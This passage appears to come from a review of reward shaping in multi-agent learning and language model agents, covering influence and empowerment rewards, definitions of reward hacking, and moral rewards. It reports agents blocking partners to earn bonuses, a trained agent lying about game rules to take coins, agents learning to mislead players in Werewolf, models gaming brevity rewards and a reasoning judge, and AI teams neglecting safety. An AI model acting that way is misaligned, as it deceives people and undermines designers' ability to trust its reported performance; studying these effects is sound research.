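Payments between agents change how much reward each agent receives for each action, and training responds only to those amounts. Wang and colleagues contrast gifting, which lets agents remain selfish, with reward shaping that forces them to care about others. Each agent does still maximise whatever it receives, but payments and reward shaping can produce the same rewards. With the contract above, the rewards in the four cells are 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 1, the same as at w = 0.5. Given the same experiences, a learner would develop the same policy in both cases. Christoffersen and colleagues also write that a contract in force directly changes the agents' rewards.

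The difference is in what the agents' owners receive. At w = 0.5, an agent that cooperates with a defector has a shaped reward of 2.5, but its owner still gets 0. Under the contract, the owner gets 2.5, provided that the reward represents something transferable, such as money. If the reward is only a number used in training, transferring it between agents doesn't compensate anyone.

It also matters whether agents consent to changes in their rewards. Agents in the gifting and LIO experiments could not refuse a reward, but any agent could veto a contract. A veto protects an agent only if it can predict what the contract will do, which is why training under random contracts helped. A veto also does not protect anyone outside the agreement. For example, two competing firms could raise their joint profit by signing a contract that fines overproduction, but their customers would pay higher prices.

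## What happens when the social term measures a stand-in for the intended good?

Cooperation is hard to measure directly, so many social terms reward something measurable that usually accompanies it. Equal earnings are one such stand-in, although agents can also earn equally by all doing badly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards added to make a task learnable also replace the true objective with a proxy. Agents may then raise the proxy without producing the intended good, as the cyclist did by riding in circles.

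Two popular stand-ins are empowerment, which measures how many different futures a person can bring about, and influence on other agents' actions. Designers like both because an agent can pursue them without knowing what the others want.

### Rewarding influence

Agents that coordinate have to respond to one another, so influence seems a reasonable sign of cooperation. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the reward

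r = αe + βc,

where e is the environment reward, c is the agent's influence, and α and β are weights. Agent k's influence depends on how much its action changed what the other agents were likely to do:

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ].

The first term in the brackets gives agent j's action probabilities after k's actual action. The second gives the same probabilities averaged over every action k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical.

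For example, suppose k turns left or right with equal probability and j follows it 90% of the time. Averaged over k's choices, j goes left half the time. When k turns left, its influence is therefore 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The influence would be 0 if j ignored k or if k always turned left, because in either case j's behaviour would not vary with k's.

The formula doesn't include agent j's reward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that an agent earns this bonus whether or not its influence benefits anyone.

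Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus on groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, the games Hughes and colleagues had used to study inequity aversion. The table shows the final collective reward.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
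| Influence through actions, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat selfish training in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. These results come from the best settings Jaques and colleagues found in a search. They also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. With one fewer harvester, the orchard survived more easily and the total reward rose, which would have looked like cooperation.

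In one Cleanup group, the influence bonus worked as a designer would hope. The one agent that received it moved only when it was going for an apple, so a neighbour that couldn't see the apples could tell from that agent's movements whether any had grown.

In another test, one agent was trapped in a box and the other could either let it out or eat apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence bonus opened it in 88% of episodes. Freeing the partner changes what the partner does, so it earns a large influence bonus. But the agent could not shut its partner in, so the test shows that agents seek influence but not that they prefer helpful influence to harmful influence.

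### When getting in the way pays better than helping

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others in uncooperative ways. Suppose two robots share a doorway. If one helps the other, it earns a task reward of 4 and has an influence of 0.1. If it keeps stepping in and out of its partner's way, it earns a task reward of 2 but has an influence of 0.9, because its partner has to react every time. With α = 1, the shaped rewards are as follows:

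| Behaviour | Task reward | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 4 | 4.1 | 4.25 | 4.4 |
| Block | 2 | 2.9 | 4.25 | 5.6 |

Blocking lowers the robot's task reward by 2 and raises its influence by 0.8, so it becomes the better choice once β exceeds 2/0.8 = 2.5. At β = 4, a robot that switches from helping to blocking raises its shaped reward from 4.4 to 5.6 while its task reward halves. A designer who watched only the shaped reward would think training was going well.

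The best values of β in Jaques and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.146 to 4.825. These values aren't comparable with the threshold of 2.5 here, which depends on the size of the rewards in this example. Jaques and colleagues increased β gradually during training. A robot trained that way would keep helping until β passed 2.5, so someone checking its behaviour early in training would see nothing wrong.

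One possible remedy is to reward only influence that comes through messages. A listener trained only on its environment reward can ignore messages, so it should change its plans only when a message is useful to it. Consistent with this, agents that were influenced more by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues caution that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, so that a speaker that misleads others loses its influence. A message that helps the listener may still hurt the group, for example by leading the listener to pick the last apples in a patch and deplete it.

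*PIMAEX* (2025) proposes a reward with a term that multiplies influence by the influenced agent's reward. Suppose blocking has an influence of 0.9 and helping has an influence of 0.1. If blocking leaves the partner with a reward of −1, the blocker's bonus is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, which discourages blocking. But if the partner earns 3 when helped and 1 when blocked, helping earns a bonus of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and blocking earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the term still favours blocking. This happens because the term depends on the partner's reward, not on whether the influence raised it.

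### Rewarding empowerment

An assistant often doesn't know what its user wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that the assistant should increase the user's empowerment, so that the user can reach more outcomes, whichever they prefer.

Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions over the next H steps and the state that follows:

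E = I(actions; state after H steps).

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If a person is equally likely to step to any of four squares, knowing the step reveals exactly where they end up, so the mutual information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block two of the squares and a blocked step leaves the person in place, the four steps lead to three squares with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four squares, it falls to 0. The original definition of empowerment uses the mix of actions that gives the highest value, while studies of assistants usually take the person's behaviour as given and call the result effective empowerment.

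This stand-in has worked well for single users. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. They trained it on human-written code, using the longest continuations to which a language model still assigned a high enough probability. In a study with 18 participants, where the assistant's actions affected only the person using it, people preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

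### The bystander

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a second person. In their simulations, a user and a bystander each tried to reach a goal square on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. Each earned 1 for reaching a goal, and a new goal then appeared elsewhere. Both followed fixed route-planning programs, so only the assistant learned. Its reward was only the user's empowerment, which the experimenters estimated by simulating how much the user's next move affected where the user would be three steps later.

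Yang and colleagues say an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, with later steps discounted, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. For comparison, they trained other assistants to help the user reach a goal the assistant inferred. The table shows how often each kind of assistant disempowered the bystander.

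| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the definition, any loss counts, however small. An assistant with slight side effects that were as often good as bad would therefore score about 50%, so the middling figures say little by themselves. The recorded episodes, which Yang and colleagues chose from the layouts with the greatest losses, are more informative:

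- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.
- An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.
- In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared. The assistant could have moved the box that trapped it but had no reason to.
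- Some assistants froze the bystander for three steps whenever it tried to move near the user.

Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants pursuing the user's goal froze the bystander because its movements got in the way. The empowerment estimate already treated those movements as random, so the empowerment assistants had less reason to stop them. The comparison may also make the empowerment assistants in the last row look better than they are, because an assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander too.

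When the reward was the user's empowerment, however, the greater ability to move any box cut the rate from 56% to 31%, perhaps because the assistant had more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone.

An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's prospects for empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. By a theorem in the paper, the bystander loses if ηδ is greater than ε, where η is how much more often the learned assistant takes trade-offs than the random one, with later steps weighted less, and ε is an upper limit on the bystander's gains from everything else. The harm therefore depends on how often the assistant chooses trade-offs, not on whether the layout allows them.

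Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the bystander's disempowerment by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106 layouts, the joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, it raised the bystander's task reward but significantly lowered the user's.

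The designer then has to decide how much of the user's reward to give up for a bystander the assistant was not built to serve. The experiment weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct weighting to check this against. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

### When are two rewards hackable?

In the doorway, the shaped reward and the task reward can rank helping and blocking in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a general definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

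J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, raising the return under one reward can never lower it under the other.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. If the robot's policy is a list of rooms to clean, this pair of rewards is not hackable, because the robot's reward scores some lists equally that the owner ranks differently but never reverses the owner's ranking. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning the attic then earns the robot 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns it 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at 2.

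Even the first reward becomes hackable if policies can involve chance. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and does nothing else scores 0.9 on both the robot's reward and the owner's. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the robot's reward and 1 on the owner's, so the two rewards rank the two robots in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a stand-in reward can usually be hacked, meaning that a change of policy can raise the stand-in's return while lowering the intended reward's return. In a finite environment where any stochastic policy is allowed, two rewards are safe from hacking only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed.

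A policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for doing so. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of those frequencies in which return increases fastest. If two rewards define different directions, some small change of policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

Skalse and colleagues show that safe pairs of different rewards exist when policies are limited to a finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from that result, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line.

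### What this implies for a social term

The theorem applies to each agent when the other agents' policies are held fixed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of all policies: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average, and any combination of these. A social term that changes the reward in any other way makes the shaped reward and the environment reward hackable, unless one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

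In the prisoner's dilemma, the social term is meant to change the ranking, so the shaped reward should be compared with the intended objective. These two are almost always hackable as well, but so are the environment reward and the intended objective. The theorem therefore doesn't justify leaving out a social term, but it is a reason not to assume that adding one makes the reward safe.

Hackability also does not mean that training will go wrong. In the doorway example with β = 0.1, suppose the robot can also do nothing, which gives a task reward of 0 and an influence of 0. For simplicity, we treat the influence of each behaviour as fixed.

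| Policy | Task reward | Shaped reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | 4 | 4.01 |
| Help 51% of the time, otherwise do nothing | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| Always block | 2 | 2.09 |

The two rewards rank the last two policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But always helping is best under both, so a robot that learns well will end up always helping. At β = 4, the best policy under the shaped reward is to block. Both cases count as hackable under the definition, although only the second would worry most designers.

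Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward undervalues one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for several environments and found hacking in five of nine settings. Because those rewards were chosen to be flawed, the figure doesn't estimate how often social terms in general lead to hacking.

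### Sound rewards that combine badly

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking the task reward and the social term separately isn't enough to rule out hacking. The paper defines hacking as a property of the combined reward. It occurs when, for every policy that is best under the combined reward, another policy scores lower on that reward but higher on the true objective. This is stricter than hackability, because the disagreement between the combined reward and the true objective has to involve the best policies. The doorway example meets the condition at β = 4 but not at β = 0.1.

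The main example is a language model that learns to solve mathematics problems. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for a response under 200 tokens (word fragments). Both rewards are sensible, and short correct solutions exist.

However, being brief is easier than being correct. Suppose a model that tries to solve the problem is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, so its two rewards add up to 1.01 on average. A model that guesses is always brief and is correct 10% of the time, so it scores higher, with an average of 1.10. Li and colleagues prove that in a simplified model of training, any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone leads to the easier behaviour, even if the learner starts out favouring the harder one.

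In the experiments, responses shrank to about nine tokens, just enough for a bare answer. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Training reward | Smaller model (1.7 billion parameters) | Larger model (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14% | 8% |
| Correctness only | 48% | 63% |
| Correctness plus brevity | 14% | 22% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45% | 58% |

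Giving brevity a weight of 0.1 and correctness a weight of 0.9 barely helped, with success rates of 20% and 21%. This is partly because the training method compares several responses to the same problem and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. If none of eight responses is correct and one is short, the short one earns 0.1 and the rest earn 0. After rescaling, its reward is the same as if brevity had a weight of 1. The same could happen to a social term. If a robot's attempts at a task all fail equally, rescaling would magnify small differences in influence, whatever coefficient the designer chose.

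Rewarding only responses that were both correct and brief also failed. A long correct solution then earned nothing, while a bare guess occasionally earned the reward. The rule in the last row of the table gives 0 for a wrong answer, ½ for a long correct one and 1 for a short correct one. It kept most of the accuracy and shortened responses by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone.

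This rule requires the designer to know which reward should come first. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the model least, because they expect shortcuts to cause large changes. This method picked correctness in every setting they tried, but they warn that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches the true objective.

In a social dilemma, even a clear choice of main reward may not help. If an agent earns its social bonus only when it succeeds at its own task, it has no reason to give up that success for the group. In Cleanup, for instance, an agent that had to eat apples before it could earn a bonus for cleaning the river would first have to leave the river to eat.

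## Do language model agents trained with social rewards show the same effects?

Most of the agents described so far started by acting at random and learned everything from the reward. A language model has already learned from human writing, and often from further training to be helpful, before it plays its first game, so it may cooperate from the start. It can also state its reasoning, which a designer can reward as well as its actions.

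The cooperative habits are not very robust. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so would reduce their payoffs. Further training can also erode the habits, even without additions to the reward.

### Training on individual rewards

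Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of language model agents on their own rewards in three games of ten rounds each:

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs are the usual 3, 0, 5 and 1. The experimenters called the actions A and B so that the models could not simply recall what they had read about the game.
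- **Split No-Comm:** the agents divide hats, books and balls, which are worth 1 or 10 each and may be worth different amounts to the two agents. Both see all the values and say how many of each item they want. If they ask for too many, each gets a share in proportion to its request.
- **Trust-and-Split:** the agents divide ten coins by the same rule. Each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages before they make their requests.

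In Trust-and-Split, the best plan is for both agents to be honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more. That agent scores 100 and the other scores 0, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth either 50 or 5, and averages 27.5.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated some of the time at first and drifted towards defection. This drift is the clearest evidence that training removed a cooperative habit, because the Llama and Gemma models played the other two games poorly from the start. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

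An agent began to lie when it trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was not learning and ran on a low reasoning setting. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. The larger model accepted this and asked for less.

Leaving the reward alone is therefore not neutral, because in a social dilemma it teaches a cooperative model to defect.

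The obvious way to add a social reward is to give each agent the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows how this and an alternative, Advantage Alignment, worked in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
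| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of the agents' rewards did almost as well as possible with each other, but selfish partners exploited them, just as a selfish agent exploits an agent with w = 0.5 in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Changing the learning rule instead of the reward

Advantage Alignment leaves each agent's reward as it is and changes how the agent learns from it. An action's advantage is the amount by which the return that followed it exceeded the average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it had a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment also counts the partner's advantage. If Aₜ is the agent's advantage in round t and Bₜ is its partner's, the credit for the agent's action is

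Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

where β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly, so the weight on the partner's interests changes sign with the agent's recent fortunes.

For example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that cooperating in the second round has an advantage of −2 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the first round was +1, the credit for cooperating is −2 + 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.43, so training reinforces it. If the agent's first-round advantage was −1, the credit is −4.43, so training discourages it. The agents learned a rule close to copying the partner's last move.

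In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs trained with Advantage Alignment earned an average reward of 2.96 per round, against 1 without the method's extra term. In Split No-Comm they averaged 109.8, about 86% of the maximum, while greedy pairs averaged 82.5. Piche and colleagues also trained a new selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent learned to cooperate because exploiting the fixed agent did not earn it more reward.

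The method is not yet dependable. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with Olmo, a model from another family, broke down into malformed text. Each agent also needs its partner's advantages during training, which independent owners might not want to share. Finally, a β that is too large could give agents an incentive to do badly, because the extra term multiplies the two agents' advantages and is therefore positive when both are negative.

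### Rewards for moral behaviour

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did change the reward. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 in an iterated prisoner's dilemma where exploiting a cooperator scores 4. Its main opponent was a fixed program that copied the model's last move. They compared four rewards, two of them named after deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules, and utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on total welfare.

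| Training reward | Reward for each move |
|---|---|
| Game | The agent's own points |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting if the opponent's last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | The agent's points plus the opponent's |
| Game and deontological | The agent's own points, minus 3 for breaking the same rule |

In every case, the model also lost 6 for any output other than the two permitted action labels.

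The game reward taught the model to defect, and the utilitarian reward taught it to cooperate. With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated. It also came to cooperate more generally, although this reward is the same for both actions after an opponent defects. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often across five runs, while still following the rule against defecting on an opponent that had just cooperated. Both cooperation and defection can persist against an opponent that copies the model's last move, because defecting after the opponent cooperates gains 1 point from the game but loses 3 for breaking the rule, while defecting after the opponent defects gains 1 point with no penalty.

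The selfish result is odd, because defecting is a poor strategy against this opponent. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 points per round, while one that always defects gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. The model apparently learned to maximise its points one move at a time. If so, the moral rewards partly made up for short-sighted learning, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would change the behaviour of a selfish agent that planned ahead.

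Models trained on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500 unlearned some of their selfish behaviour. In later tests, they played much like models trained on the moral reward throughout.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with new action labels, against an opponent that moved at random. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where defecting would have produced the highest total. It had learned to cooperate, which raised the total in the training game, rather than to choose whichever action raised the total. It may even have learned something simpler, such as choosing the lower-numbered label, which meant "cooperate" both in training and in these tests. Swapping the meanings of the original labels changed the models' behaviour,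 so they had at least partly learned about the labels themselves.

A designer can also teach such preferences without a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) worked out what a self-interested agent and a moral one would each choose in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices. The designer still has to write the moral agent's preferences as a formula.

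### Rewarding the stated reasoning

Rewards for reasoning can also shift what models choose. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason within a particular moral framework, then tested them on unfamiliar dilemmas. The deontological model's alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Utilitarian training also worked, but virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, was harder to teach.

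Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, compared rewards for actions with rewards for reasoning, and asked whether the results would hold under hostile instructions. He trained three models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. One group received only the game's points, another also received half of an action-level moral reward like Tennant and colleagues', and a third received the points plus half of a reasoning score. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it was sound, followed deontological principles and supported the chosen action, and deducted points for treating the situation as a mere game.

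The models then had to choose what to do in 30 stories, for example whether a poor family should get medicine it could not pay for. Singh rated each choice from 0 (ethical) to 1 (unethical). He repeated the test with five hostile personas, which are instructions to act as someone who disregards morality. The table shows how much the unethical score rose on average.

| Training | Gemma, 27 billion parameters | Gemma, 9 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
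|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.046 |
| Game points only | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| Points and action reward | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Points and reasoning reward | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.027 |

Both moral rewards made the largest model much more resistant, by about the same amount. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma shows the same pattern with more uncertainty, and the differences for Llama are too small to be conclusive.

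A larger test on the biggest model, with 205 stories and five runs, checked whether the content of the reward mattered. A quarter of the training games included a hostile persona. A model given random rewards between 0 and 4 was hardly more resistant than the untrained one (a rise of 0.168 against 0.175), so meeting hostile personas in training was not enough by itself. The rise was 0.045 with the action reward and 0.030 with the reasoning reward.

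The action reward's contribution is less clear. The model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds before training, so this reward applied in fewer than 1% of games. Singh did not test an equally rare reward with no moral content, so can't say whether the moral content made the difference.

Training with either moral reward lowered the largest model's accuracy on a separate test of moral judgement from 78% to 66.5%. Attacks using personas based on named fictional characters still worked fairly well. With one of these personas, the model trained on reasoning had an unethical score of 0.167, compared with 0.045 under no attack and 0.280 for an untrained model under the same attack.

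A score for reasoning is another proxy, and a model can raise it by writing what the judge scores highly. Singh suggests a model might do this by writing longer answers, hedging more or naming ethical theories. The judge's scores barely varied for a 2-billion-parameter model, which Singh thinks learned to sound ethical without acting differently. Nobody had checked the judge against human moral judgements, so part of the gain may come from imitating Claude's preferences.

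### Changing one agent's payoffs

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of LLM agents, each made up of a shaper and its partner. The partner updated its policy after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to increase its total reward over all of them, so it could learn how its behaviour affected what its partner learned.

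With ordinary payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper used this advantage to exploit its partner, averaging 3.96 out of a possible 4 points per round while the partner averaged 0.10. When two ordinary learners played each other, both defected and got 1 point each per round.

The experimenters then changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it 6 instead of 3. They also considered giving it the sum of both agents' payoffs.

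| Shaper's action, partner's action | Original | Bonus for mutual cooperation | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the bonus, all runs ended in mutual cooperation. The shaper's average reward was 5.88 and its partner's was 2.86. About half of the shaper's reward came from the bonus, so its environment reward was close to 3.

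Rewarding the shaper with the sum of payoffs moved the equilibrium to an outcome where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. As the table shows, the shaper then does better by cooperating even against a defector (4 rather than 2), so it has no reason to respond to a defection. With the bonus, it still prefers to defect against a defector (1 rather than 0) and can make its cooperation conditional on its partner's.

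The shaper also had to influence what its partner learned, because the bonus alone would not have been enough. The partner's payoffs had not changed, so it still gained by defecting in a single round, and two ordinary learners in this game ended up defecting.

In the stag hunt, Garcia Segura and colleagues did not need to change any payoffs, because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. Each agent got 4 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hares. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares. Hunting stag was not very risky, since it was the better choice for any agent whose partner did so more than half the time. With a shaper, both agents averaged 3.96. Whether the slower learning schedule led to exploitation or cooperation thus depended on the payoffs.

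### Rewarding influence over a group

In the gridworld experiments of Jaques and colleagues, an agent earned its influence bonus for changing the other agents' behaviour in any way. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, instead rewarded changes in a chosen direction. In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, players have secret roles and try to work out or conceal who is on which side.

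Rewarding agents only for winning worked poorly. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but finished at about 0.38. A win depends on many messages and votes, including other players' mistakes, so this signal has the same credit assignment problem as a shared team reward.

Rewards for influence gave a clearer signal. In one test based on Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team before and after reading the trained agent's message. The agent's reward depended on whether the final vote had the intended outcome and how many votes had shifted toward it. Over training, the intended outcome became 11% to 21% more common, depending on the model.

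In another test, the trained agent secretly sided with the werewolf and had to get the other players to blame and vote against the wrong player. All five models learned to do this better, improving by between 2% and 29%.

For whole games, Zhang and colleagues combined the influence reward with one for identifying hidden roles correctly. When they trained the good side in Werewolf, they rewarded influence only if it led others to vote against an actual wolf. In six-player games, the good side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. In an experiment with prompts alone, asking one model to plan its influence cut its win rate from 21% to 12%, while asking it to work out the roles as well raised it to 34%, which suggests why the combination matters.

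Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding influence alone risks "effective but misaligned influence". Their remedy relies on the game program's record of which players are wolves. The designer of, for example, an assistant that takes part in meetings would have no such record of which way the group should move.

### Changing roles instead of rewards

Groups of language models can also do badly when no agent has a reason to defect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers did no further training and changed only the agents' instructions and how the agents worked together.

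In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to favour.

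Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When they did notice a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job.

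Several remedies, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, did not reliably help. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly across models. Only combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked reliably.

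This resembles the lazy agent problem with a shared reward. Making one agent the safety lead gives it a clear share of the outcome, as a difference reward does, but through instructions instead of reward. But all the agents in these teams had the same goals. In a social dilemma, a safety lead trained on its own reward would still gain by defecting.

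## How can a designer test whether shaped rewards still serve the intended objective?

Training usually raises the shaped reward whether or not the agents get better at what the designer wanted, so the designer needs tests that don't rely on that reward. Some tests need only a few extra measurements, while others require retraining the agents.

### Keeping the scores apart

The simplest test is to run the trained agents and score them separately on the intended objective, the environment reward and the social term. In the doorway example, the designer would see the robot's task reward fall as its influence bonus rose.

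A small social term in the reward may still be sustaining the agents' behaviour. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a planner that observed two learners playing a prisoner's dilemma and gave them extra rewards and penalties to raise their total reward. At first it rewarded cooperation. Once defection had become rare, penalising it took less intervention, so the planner switched to penalties and soon had almost none to hand out. The learners went back to defecting when the experimenters switched the planner off, so a social term near zero did not mean that they no longer needed it.

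Scores can also depend on when during training the designer measures them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a language model trained on a collective reward and tested in games outside its training. In a public goods game without punishment, a small version of the model contributed 81% of its money at training step 100, 31% at step 150 and just over 50% in the last steps. In a stag hunt, it chose the stag less and less often after step 100, and its reasoning focused more on the safety of the guaranteed payoff. A designer would catch such a decline by running several games with copies of the model saved throughout training.

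### Selecting rewards by the original score

A designer can also use the original objective to choose between shaping rewards. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, did this in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which two agents both receive 20 for each soup they deliver and nothing for the steps before. Their method repeats five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads a description of the task and the results of earlier attempts, then writes four programs that compute an extra reward for each agent.
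2. **Check.** Each program must run, give the same output for the same input and keep its rewards within bounds. The language model gets a few chances to repair errors.
3. **Train.** For each program, new agents learn from scratch on the delivery reward plus a fixed multiple of the extra reward.
4. **Score.** The experimenters rank the programs by the delivery reward alone.
5. **Diagnose.** The language model receives the scores and three diagnostics before it writes the next four programs.

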